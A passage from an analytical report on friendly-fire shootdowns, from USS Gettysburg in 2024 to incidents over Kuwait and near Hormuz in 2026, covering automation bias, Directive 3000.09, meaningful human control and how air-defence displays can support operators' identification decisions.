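The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that watch teams across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025) reports that crew members also relied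 too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

This fits the definition of automation bias, but in an unusual form. The crew of *Gettysburg* seem to have relied on the absence of a friendly label, whereas in the Tornado case the computer had labelled the target hostile. Training that teaches operators to question only hostile labels would not address this form of the bias.

The finding about available information needs some caution, because information can be available to a strike group without reaching the captain, and investigators had months to assemble what the crew had to piece together during an attack. The investigators acknowledged that earlier events, some beyond the captain's control, had limited the options, and that the watch team could not help the captain regain an understanding of the situation. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking which warning signs the captain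 saw. There is therefore stronger evidence that the group as a whole could have prevented the shot than that the captain alone could have.

The Navy's public summary leaves out much of the technical side. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists the causes as a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although its article lists malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. But the investigators' conclusion, which TWZ quotes, includes the deficient IFF and Link 16 equipment. Anyone who worked only from the summary might retrain the crews and leave the equipment fault in place.

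The Navy addressed both. Officers told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The service spent more than $55 million correcting AEGIS deficiencies and introduced 15 training initiatives, but it has not published results showing that crews now make fewer identification errors. A senior official admitted that they could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen.

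Vice Admiral Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted blame for failing to assess the accumulated risk in the strike group. This may be the most useful admission for designers of oversight. A ship can often manage with an unreliable IFF set, a crew new to the group, or reduced radar coverage. *Gettysburg* had all three problems during a combat recovery of aircraft, and nobody had the job of assessing their combined risk. A commander could decide in advance which combinations of faults require a second ship to confirm any unknown track near the carrier's return route before *Gettysburg* fires.

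### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

*Gettysburg* and its targets belonged to the same navy. But ten months earlier, in February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an ally's drone, an American MQ-9 Reaper, and no human check stopped the attack. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online says the drone survived because a malfunction in the warship's radar kept the missiles from reaching it.

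On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defences" had shot the jets down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait's defence ministry at first said only that several American aircraft had crashed (Jennings, 2026, *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire’, crews eject*). Kuwait also acknowledged the incident and helped to recover the crews, according to AVweb's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*.

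Neither government said which Kuwaiti unit had fired. The Wall Street Journal, citing an unnamed US official, reported that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles. A second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Central Command declined to comment while the investigation continued.

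Some physical evidence supports this account. Air Data News considers the damage visible on one F-15E, including its missing twin tails, consistent with a missile striking from behind, but this does not establish who fired the missile. In June, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) still described the single-fighter account as uncorroborated.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. The listing supports the official classification but does not explain the mistake. Neither government appears to have published the findings of its investigation.

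Without those findings, allies cannot tell what to fix. If a Kuwaiti ground battery fired, investigators would need to examine its classification software, IFF codes and engagement orders. If a fighter pilot fired, they would more urgently need to know what the pilot could see, whether a ground controller had approved the shots, and whether that controller knew the Americans' route. Changing a ground battery's software would not prevent the second kind of mistake.

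If the Kuwaitis queried the three F-15Es and saw no replies, a shared cause is more likely than three separate breakdowns. If each jet's transponder had a 5 per cent chance of failing to answer, independently of the others, all three would fail together only once in 8,000 such flights. The Americans might all have used a code that the Kuwaitis had not loaded, for example, or the equipment sending the query might have been faulty. It may also be that nobody sent a query, or that someone disregarded a friendly reply.

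Three Iranian pilots have offered another explanation. In a June interview on Iranian state television, they claimed to have flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait below 50 feet and in radio silence, and to have bombed a US Army camp there. They said the raid confused the Kuwaitis into firing on the Americans. The pilots hid their faces, and Iran has an obvious interest in taking credit. But TWZ (2026) notes that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers in the same week, so a Kuwaiti crew had good reason to expect hostile jets as well as drones. This makes the mistake easier to understand, but it also means that telling crews to assume every jet was friendly would have been unsafe.

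### The claim that AI was to blame

Three days after the losses, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked them to the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. The article presents no evidence that AI identified the F-15Es or fired at them, and says the public may never learn whether software, human error or both caused the losses.

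The magazine's argument relies mainly on the possibility that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. It calls this the "general consensus" without supporting that description, and it also mentions the competing report about the F/A-18. Even if a Patriot did fire, that would not show that machine learning was involved, any more than the Patriot firings in 2003 did. If the F/A-18 report is right, a human pilot launched the missiles, and blaming AI would require evidence that a learned model had misled the pilot or a controller.

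New Lines Magazine more reasonably asks whether all three transponders failed or whether someone on the Kuwaiti side missed their replies. It is also right that software and people can fail together, as they did in 2003 and aboard *Gettysburg*. But calling every such failure an AI failure can lead to the wrong remedy. A ban on machine-learning targeting would not have repaired the cruiser's IFF or ensured that the new watch knew it was broken.

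### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command also said Iranian forces had launched several drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces in the area before the F-16 went down.

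CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) treats this as confirmation of friendly fire, which is reasonable, but the command has not said what type of aircraft was responsible. According to DeCamp's *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (2026), the New York Times had reported that the leading theory was a shot from a second F-16 and the alternative was an Iranian missile. Iran's armed forces also blamed another American F-16, while a semi-official Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether anything hit the jet before it went down.

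"Incorrect targeting" could describe several failures. The other pilot might have identified the F-16 as hostile, or aimed at a real drone while the weapon locked onto the F-16. A controller or data link might also have passed on a wrong label. The full investigation is still under way.

### Where each loss went wrong

Of the three incidents that destroyed aircraft, only the one over Kuwait involved forces from different countries. The other two involved only American forces, and the *Gettysburg* incident shows that forces from one country, with common equipment and a common language, can still fail to share what they know. The German attack on the Reaper also crossed national lines, but the drone survived.

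No public evidence found so far indicates that machine learning caused any of these losses. In the *Gettysburg* case, this is some evidence that it did not, because investigators described the causes in detail, although the Navy redacted parts of their report. It is only weak evidence for Kuwait and Hormuz, because the public does not yet know how those mistakes happened. The table therefore leaves most of the possible failures in those two cases open.

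| Possible failure | *Gettysburg*, December 2024 | Kuwait, March 2026 | Hormuz, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Failed: IFF was faulty and the crew took jets for missiles | Failed, but the reason is not public | Targeting error confirmed, but misidentification is not |
| Shared picture | Failed: Link 16 was unreliable and radar coverage was reduced | Not public | Not public |
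| Procedure | Failed: the new watch did not know about the IFF fault | Not public | Not public |
| Training | Failed: the ship and its group had practised too little together | Not public | Not public |
| Cease-fire | Failed: no order came for almost five minutes | Not public | Not public |

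## Deciding what to automate and where a person must decide

On the night *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets, the captain made the final decision. What the captain knew had already been shaped by smaller decisions, such as how much radar coverage to give up for a helicopter landing and what to tell the new watch. A designer who specifies only who gives the order to fire leaves these smaller decisions to habit or a default setting.

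Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a method for deciding what to automate. They divided the work that people and machines share into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An air defence battery might fully automate its radar search, let the computer suggest what each detected object is, and leave the choice of target to a person.

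An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank has ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The most important boundary for air defence is in the middle, between human approval and supervised automation. The screen and buttons may look almost the same in both cases, but under supervised automation the system acts unless the operator stops it, rather than waiting for approval.

The designer starts by listing every decision in an engagement and choosing a provisional level of automation for each. Parasuraman and colleagues would then judge each choice mainly by its effect on people, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skills. They would also consider how reliable the automation is and what a wrong action would lead to. Automatic identification, for example, reduces workload but can leave a crew unaware of friendly traffic, as it did with Patriot.

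The four stages are not fully separate in practice. If a computer labels a track hostile and the crew has no other evidence, the crew still chooses the target but relies entirely on the computer's label to do so. More automation can also increase human control. For example, software that warns the operator when a track labeled as a missile is flying at the speed of a jet gives the operator a better reason to refuse to fire.

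### Defaults, stops and records

For each automated decision, the designer has to specify what happens if nobody responds, who can stop it, how long stopping it takes and what the system records. The table gives example answers for a coalition battery. The times are invented, and a real unit would have to measure its own.

| Decision | Who decides | If nobody responds | Who can stop or reverse it, and how fast | Record |
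|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a track as clutter | Computer | Track moves to a list of hidden tracks | Operator, 2 seconds | Rule applied and radar data |
| Label a track | Computer suggests, operator confirms | Label stays "unknown" | Operator or allied controller, 5 seconds | Evidence for and against, state of IFF and data links |
| Attack an aircraft | Person with engagement authority | No shot | Any crew member or allied controller, 5 seconds | Who approved and what the screen showed |
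| Attack a ballistic missile during a mass attack | Computer | Battery fires | Operator, 3 seconds | Measured speed and path, time of the warning |
| Continue an interceptor's flight | Computer | Interceptor continues | Operator, on a "hold fire" order, 3 seconds | Time of each order and response |
| Stay in automatic mode | Battery commander | Mode expires after 20 minutes | Commander or higher headquarters, 10 seconds | Who changed the mode, why, and which allies acknowledged it |

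A default reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. In the earlier example of 50 aircraft, an aircraft that did not answer an IFF query had a 29 per cent chance of being hostile. If shooting down a friend and letting an attacker through are equally bad, the battery should fire only when that chance exceeds 50 per cent, so the default should be to hold fire. If letting the attacker through is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 per cent and the default should be to fire. A commander should set that ratio openly, because otherwise a programmer will set it without meaning to, and allies whose aircraft are at risk should know what it is.

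When an operator does not object to a shot, the records should help investigators tell whether the operator had looked at the track and agreed, or was busy with another one. The system should also record the labels that crews rejected, because they are needed to calculate how often a crew catches the computer's mistakes. A failed recorder should trigger a warning like any other fault. Riggs reported that the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had a broken recorder.

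### An illustrative time budget

Suppose a missile flies straight at a battery at 1 km per second. The radar detects it at 90 km, and the last point at which the battery can commit to an interception is 30 km away. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real system. The time left for a person is

(detection range − last decision range) ÷ speed − machine time.

The missile covers the 60 km in 60 seconds. Forming a reliable track and preparing the launch take 25 seconds, which leaves 35. If three missiles arrive together and one operator must handle them all, the operator has less than 12 seconds for each.

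Whether 35 seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to do. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to check a track's label on the display against the object's speed and height, and 20 seconds to ask an allied controller whether the object is one of theirs. With one track, the operator can do both and have 10 seconds left. With three, the display checks take 15 seconds and leave time for one call, so the operator must choose which track to call about. With four, the checks leave too little time for a call, and with eight, the operator cannot finish the checks.

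With eight tracks, the operator's approval is clearly nominal for at least some of them, but it can become nominal with far fewer. Approval is also largely nominal when an operator has a full minute but no evidence beyond what the computer has already used. The crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position.

Headquarters staff can run out of time too. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If software proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, five people must work without a break to keep up. Unlike a battery under attack, though, headquarters staff can let the queue grow.

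The time available to the operator also depends on what the object is. A returning jet at 250 metres per second needs 240 seconds to cover the same 60 km, which leaves the operator 215 seconds. If the computer mislabels the jet as a fast missile and bases the countdown on that label, the crew will rush unnecessarily. The countdown should therefore use the measured speed. This also works for the cruise missiles that fly as slowly as some jets, because the crew does have the extra time.

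There is also a deadline for stopping a shot after launch. If an interceptor averages 1 km per second and leaves when that jet is 30 km away, they meet in 24 seconds. Suppose the pilot sends a warning at launch, and it goes to a national controller, then a coalition command post, then a battalion and finally the battery. If each of the four handovers takes 8 seconds, the warning arrives after 32 seconds, which is 8 seconds too late. A direct channel from the national controller to the battery cuts this to 16 seconds, leaving 8 for the crew and the missile to respond.

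### Ways to make the decision real again

Earlier detection is the most obvious remedy. If an ally's radar aircraft sees the missile at 120 km, the operator gains 30 seconds and has almost 22 seconds for each of three simultaneous tracks. The gain disappears if the data link fails, as it did aboard *Gettysburg*. Commanders can also make part of the decision hours earlier, for instance by authorising fire at ballistic missiles from a known launch area during a set period. This gives them time to consult lawyers and allies, but they have to decide without knowing who will be in the sky.

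Narrower zones make a wrong decision less likely by keeping friendly aircraft away from the battery, though they don't allow more time to decide. If a restricted zone cuts the number of friendly aircraft for each hostile one from 49 to 4, the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile rises from 29 to about 83 per cent. That figure assumes that transponders fail as rarely inside the zone as outside it, but the friendly pilots most likely to stray into the zone are those with damaged aircraft, whose transponders may have failed as well.

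A commander can change a weapon-control state faster than a flight route. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. With the state set, crews know how to treat unknown tracks and do not have to debate it during an attack. As the loss of the Tornado showed, these states give little protection unless the order also specifies what evidence counts as identification, such as a hostile flight profile confirmed by a second type of sensor.

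The battery can also fire automatically at a few set classes of target and leave everything else to a person. If two of the three tracks in the example are ballistic missiles, the operator gets the full 35 seconds for the third. But the computer could put a jet in the wrong class, as it did with the F/A-18s in 2003. Defining the class by measured speed and path, with a separate check on both, would help. Even that might not have saved Lieutenant White if Hawley is right that interference created a false track, since the measurements could have been false too.

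Zones and routes that keep friendly aircraft away from batteries seem the best of these remedies to start with, because they still offer some protection when both the crew and the computer are wrong. Automatic fire is easiest to justify inside such a zone, against targets too fast for a person to handle.

### Changing the level during an operation

The designer has to write down in advance which conditions raise or lower the level of automation. For example, a battery might allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles once more than three arrive within a minute. It might return to human approval when ten minutes pass without another missile, or as soon as friendly strike aircraft start flying back. Losing IFF, a data link or the recorder should also prompt a review of the level of automation.

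A mass attack is a reason to automate more and a broken IFF set is a reason to automate less, but a crew can face both, as *Gettysburg*'s did within a few hours. One possible rule is to limit automatic fire during an IFF failure to objects faster than any friendly aircraft in the area. People would then have to decide whether to fire on subsonic cruise missiles, and one might get through. The commander should accept that risk beforehand or choose a different rule, because the watch team will not have time to weigh it.

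The computer can recommend a change of level, but a person should make it. Every unit whose orders change meaning as a result should acknowledge the change.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy leaves most of these choices open. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define that phrase. The 2012 version contained the same phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up that version's ambiguities. The directive also does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023).

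Its narrower provisions are more useful to a designer. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. If Patriot's controls had met that standard in 2003, they would have shown that readying a launcher would also fire it.

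The definitions also affect stop controls and target selection. An operator-supervised weapon must allow operators to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If an ally's warning takes 32 seconds to reach a battery and the missile needs only 24 to reach its target, the battery has a stop control but arguably fails that test. The directive counts choosing a particular flight of enemy aircraft as selecting a target, but not choosing a whole type of aircraft. A battery that fires by itself at every missile of a certain type is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the type.

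Whether a supervised defensive weapon is exempt from senior review depends on how the military intends to use it. A commander would need specific approval to use an automatic mode meant for defending a base to clear a wide area of sky. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. It does require weapons that contain AI to be tested for whether the AI is robust. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore too broad when it reports that the directive sets no specific testing protocols for AI.

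The directive's wording may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest available to designers. The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive and calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. A force could arguably meet that definition by fixing a fault after it had already caused the loss of a friendly aircraft.

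Senator Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon a week after the memorandum that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire against American and allied forces. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when an AI targeting recommendation is wrong, and whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory. The Senate Armed Services Committee put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase on its own, though it might still have wide latitude to interpret it.

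### When a person should exercise judgment

Some advocates want a person to exercise control at the moment of firing. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the British campaign group Article 36 did most to promote "meaningful human control" over individual attacks as a legal requirement. In an earlier paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) separate the quality of human involvement, which depends on training and design, from the control privileges that only human operators should have. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air University, argues that autonomous weapons do not inherently violate the laws of war, but still recommends meaningful human control as an additional requirement.

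Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on personal experience to defend human judgment. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but argues that a machine should not make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend.

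The case is awkward for this position, since a trained leader made the wrong call even though several sources agreed. Speed is an even bigger problem in air defence, because nobody can exercise much judgment over eight missiles in 35 seconds. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", where the sky is predictable and objects are easy to tell apart. The losses over Iraq and the Red Sea suggest that Ramos concedes too much. A better reply is that with many targets, a person has time to find information the computer lacks. For example, the Patriot officers who waited to examine the flight data in 2003 did not fire.

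Others see human control as exercised mainly through a weapon's design. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from the legal duties of attackers, such as checking that a target is lawful and cancelling an attack if circumstances change. It argues that attackers can sometimes meet these duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, but that other situations may require a great deal of direct human involvement. Directive 3000.09 takes a broadly similar approach, since its main requirement concerns how engineers design the weapon.

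Patriot is a counterexample to the argument that firing decisions should be automated because rules can be tested in advance. The Army took it to war with faults that tests had already revealed. Supporters can answer that the Army had the evidence and failed to act on it, and that engineers can run a firing rule through thousands of simulated attacks but cannot test one captain's judgment on one night that way. This answer is convincing only if someone outside the programme can refuse to field a weapon that fails, and if the tests include the friendly traffic it will meet.

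Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people could authorise a weapon's actions beforehand, through "advance control directives", when an operation is too fast or too slow for normal human supervision. Patients do something similar when they leave instructions before surgery for choices that may arise while they are under anaesthetic. A directive for a battery might specify the commander, the permitted targets, the area, the hours and the events that cancel the permission.

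The commander would be giving permission for situations that have not yet arisen. No list of conditions will cover every case, such as a damaged jet returning late by the wrong route, and a signature from the previous afternoon could become as much a formality as a hurried button press. But the commander can set the permission to expire quickly and to cancel automatically if IFF fails or a friendly aircraft goes missing. The commander may also exercise more judgment when deciding over several hours with allied officers in the room than when deciding in 12 seconds. The proposal is still conceptual, and it would be harder to apply in a coalition whose members, as The Cove points out, work under different policy wordings.

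These positions are easier to reconcile for a particular target than in general. When an unknown aircraft leaves the crew 215 seconds to respond, there is little reason not to have a person decide at the moment of firing. When eight missiles leave 35 seconds, the decision has to be made earlier, by the people who design the automatic mode and the commander who permits its use. That commander should expect the same scrutiny after a mistake as an officer who gave the order to fire.

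## Designing what the operator sees

An operator with 215 seconds to decide about an unknown aircraft can do little but agree with the computer if the screen shows only the word "hostile". The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists situational awareness, enough time, and a working control or communication link as the three things a supervisor needs to step in. Engineers can test the time and the control with a stopwatch, but awareness is harder to test because it depends on what the display shows and whether a busy crew takes it in.

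### What a "hostile" label is worth

In an illustrative case, 95 of the 100 tracks in the sky are friendly and 5 are hostile. The software labels 98 per cent of hostile tracks as hostile, but it also gives that label to 2 per cent of friendly tracks. On average it produces 4.9 correct "hostile" labels and 1.9 wrong ones, so about 28 per cent of the tracks marked hostile are friendly. An operator who had heard that the software was 98 per cent accurate would probably expect that figure to be 2 per cent.

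Suppose an IFF fault raises the share of friends labelled hostile to 10 per cent. Most "hostile" labels would then be wrong. The operator's guess of 2 per cent would be right only if IFF worked and there were as many enemies as friends in the sky.

| Illustrative situation | Hostiles labelled hostile | Friends labelled hostile | Friends among "hostile" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 friends, 5 hostiles | 4.9 | 1.9 | 28% |
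| Same traffic, IFF fault | 4.9 | 9.5 | 66% |
| 50 friends, 50 hostiles, no fault | 49 | 1 | 2% |

The symbol on the screen looks the same in all three situations, and a fixed confidence score of 98 per cent would too. That score is the share of hostile tracks that the software labels hostile. The operator needs to know how likely a track labelled hostile is to be hostile, which is 72 per cent in normal traffic and 34 per cent during the fault. With the firing threshold at 50 per cent, as in the earlier example, the label alone justifies firing in normal traffic but not during the fault.

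To display a better number, the software would need a current estimate of the traffic and a reliable report on how well IFF is working. The traffic estimate has to come from flight schedules and allied controllers, and it will be rough. A message such as "about one in four aircraft with this label is a friend" reflects that roughness better than a figure with a decimal point. The message should change as soon as IFF fails.

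Independent evidence can help more than a better score. Suppose a check of speed and flight path confirms as hostile 90 per cent of the real hostiles but only 10 per cent of the mislabelled friends. During the IFF fault, firing only after that check would cut the share of friends among those fired on from 66 to about 18 per cent, but it would also mean holding fire on one in ten of the hostiles the software had found. Querying again with the same broken IFF set would leave the share close to 66 per cent. The operator can tell these two checks apart only if the display shows where each piece of evidence came from.

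### Five things to show beside the label

The display should first show the evidence for and against the label. For the Tornado in 2003, this might have included a descent towards the battery, no IFF reply, and a position near a published return route. The display should mark the items that the computer has already used, so that the crew does not count them again as separate evidence. It should also show height and speed as trends. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, blames a poor display for making the crew of the *Vincennes* think the airliner was descending. The correct altitude data that Kahn and colleagues describe may have been hard to read as a trend, and a small graph of the last minute's altitude would have been easier to read under stress.

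Operators also need to see the age and source of the information. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 km in ten seconds and 150 km in ten minutes, so an old symbol may be far from the aircraft. Designers can make a symbol fade as its last measurement ages. They can also label each track with the sensor that first reported it, so an operator can see when four matching allied reports all came from one radar.

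The display also has to show whether IFF and the data links are working. The crew of *Gettysburg* had no such warning when the watch changed. "No reply" could mean that a working set sent a query and got no answer, that the set is faulty, that the battery lacks the right codes, or that nobody sent a query. The display needs different wording for each case.

Software could detect some IFF faults by regularly querying aircraft that it already knows to be friendly from their data-link reports. Several friendly aircraft, like the three F-15Es over Kuwait, are unlikely to all fail to reply by chance, so three failures in a row would strongly suggest a fault in the battery's own IFF set or codes. This test needs a working data link and a few known friendly aircraft in range, and *Gettysburg* would have lacked a working link for much of the evening.

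Software that merges reports usually produces one label, which can hide disagreement between sensors or allies. Puscas reports that many specialists reject the idea that a well-designed screen reduces complexity, and think it often just hides it. A single label for two conflicting reports does this. A split symbol would be clearer for the operator, with a panel showing, for example, that the battery's radar indicates a missile while an allied controller lists a returning jet. The panel should also name the person to call.

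Finally, the display should list any other possible identity and the observation that would distinguish between them. For example, it could read "Missile, or jet descending to land; a jet should level off within 20 seconds," which gives the operator a reason to wait. The RAF board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. To save the operator's attention, the list should leave out alternatives that would not change the decision, such as two models of the same enemy missile.

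All this information takes time to read. The times below are illustrative, and a designer would have to measure them with real crews.

| Information | Where it appears | Time per track |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against | Panel that opens with the track | 4 seconds |
| Age and source | Fading symbol, with the source in the panel | 2 seconds |
| State of IFF and data links | Always visible beside the IFF result | 1 second |
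| Disagreements | Split symbol, with both reports in the panel | 3 seconds |
| Other possible identities | Second line under the label | 2 seconds |

Reading everything takes 12 seconds in total. An operator facing three missiles in the earlier example has slightly less than that for each, so reading everything would leave no time to call an ally. With the returning jet, the operator has 215 seconds, which is ample time to read it all. The display should therefore show less as time runs out, perhaps only the state of IFF and the strongest evidence against the label. Puscas makes the related point that explanations can add to an operator's workload during intense combat.

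Hiding details until the operator hovers over them saves space, but the operator may miss some of them. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two ways of showing uncertainty about AI-identified targets on a simulated military map. One used labels that were always visible, and the other used dots that revealed the probability when the user hovered over them. Users understood the situation better with the labels, which ensured that they read all the probabilities. The experiment had few users and tested only two designs. On a screen with 100 tracks, permanent labels would soon overlap, so a sensible compromise is to reserve them for tracks that the battery might fire at in the next few minutes.

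### Confidence scores

Puscas criticises displays that give, say, an 87 per cent probability that an object is a legitimate target. The operator does not know whether 87 per cent is enough to fire, or what else the object might be. Firing at a decoy wastes a missile, but firing at an allied jet may kill its crew. The operator learns more from a display that names the alternative than from one that gives a more precise percentage.

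Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 Australian students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated defence missions. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. For about half the students, the aid also reported that it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These ratings were accurate, as the advice was right in 90 per cent of the "highly" confident missions and 60 per cent of the "somewhat" confident ones.

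The students who saw the scores did no better overall than those who did not. They accepted 89 per cent of correct recommendations, compared with 88 per cent without scores, and rejected 72 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 73. But they did use the scores, catching 74 per cent of the aid's errors when it was somewhat confident and only 64 per cent when it was highly confident. In air defence, this would put allied aircraft at most risk when the computer misidentified them with high confidence.

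Other experiments had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots using an automated aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from case to case were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many in the first group always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and they did no better with a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage.

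The icing and dot experiments were civilian, and the students choosing vehicles were not trained crews. Still, the results give little support for relying on a confidence score as the main safeguard. A changing score is better than a fixed one, and a drop in confidence could be a useful prompt to check. The operator should still check speed and IFF when the score is high.

### Explanations that help people agree

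Designers often hope that people will catch a machine's mistakes if they can see how it reached its answer. The same experiment tested this by showing each of its 131 students a basic display and a detailed one. The detailed display showed which environmental factors the aid had used and how each had changed its calculation. When the aid was wrong, an attentive student could find the missing factor or wrong number by comparing the graph with the map.

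With the detailed display, the students accepted 91 per cent of the correct advice, compared with about 86 per cent with the basic display. They also decided about a second faster and found the work easier. But they rejected 73 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 72 per cent with the basic display, so the explanation hardly helped them catch the aid's mistakes. The detailed display is useful if operators are ignoring good warnings, but it would have done little for the aircrews shot down in 2003.

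An aid's reliability also affects how people use it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 people on a similar task, giving some an aid that was right 65 per cent of the time and others one that was right 90 per cent of the time. When the aids showed more of their calculations, people no longer rejected good advice more often from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. But this did not stop people from accepting the more reliable aid's rare mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people check a reliable machine less closely, which is rational until the machine makes a serious error. The second result is more relevant to air defence, because a military is unlikely to field a computer that is wrong a third of the time.

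*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and found that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and can strengthen misplaced trust. Complicated explanations overload people, while very simple ones can hide the AI's uncertainty. In a study of 92 radiologists, coloured maps showing where the AI had found signs of cancer helped when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the doctors concentrated on the highlighted areas.

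The review also includes a more encouraging experiment, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. This suggests that an air defence display should give explanations the operator can check before a missile arrives. An operator can quickly compare "Speed 240 metres per second, too slow for this missile type" with the radar measurement. A list of the twelve features that most influenced a learned model may be accurate, but the operator cannot check it in time.

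### Asking for a judgment before showing the advice

Once people have seen a machine's answer, they find it hard to judge independently. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 27 radiologists in which wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. One remedy is to make people do some work of their own before they can accept the advice.

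In the best-known test of this idea, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These arrangements reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. However, people liked them less, and tended to give higher ratings to systems they performed worse with. A military that chooses the display its operators prefer may therefore pick the less safe one.

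Romeo and Conti's review concludes that getting users to verify advice is the most promising way to reduce automation bias. In a hiring experiment with 93 people, those who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Warning participants that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. The review did not combine its studies into a single estimate, so designers cannot use it to predict how much such prompts would help.

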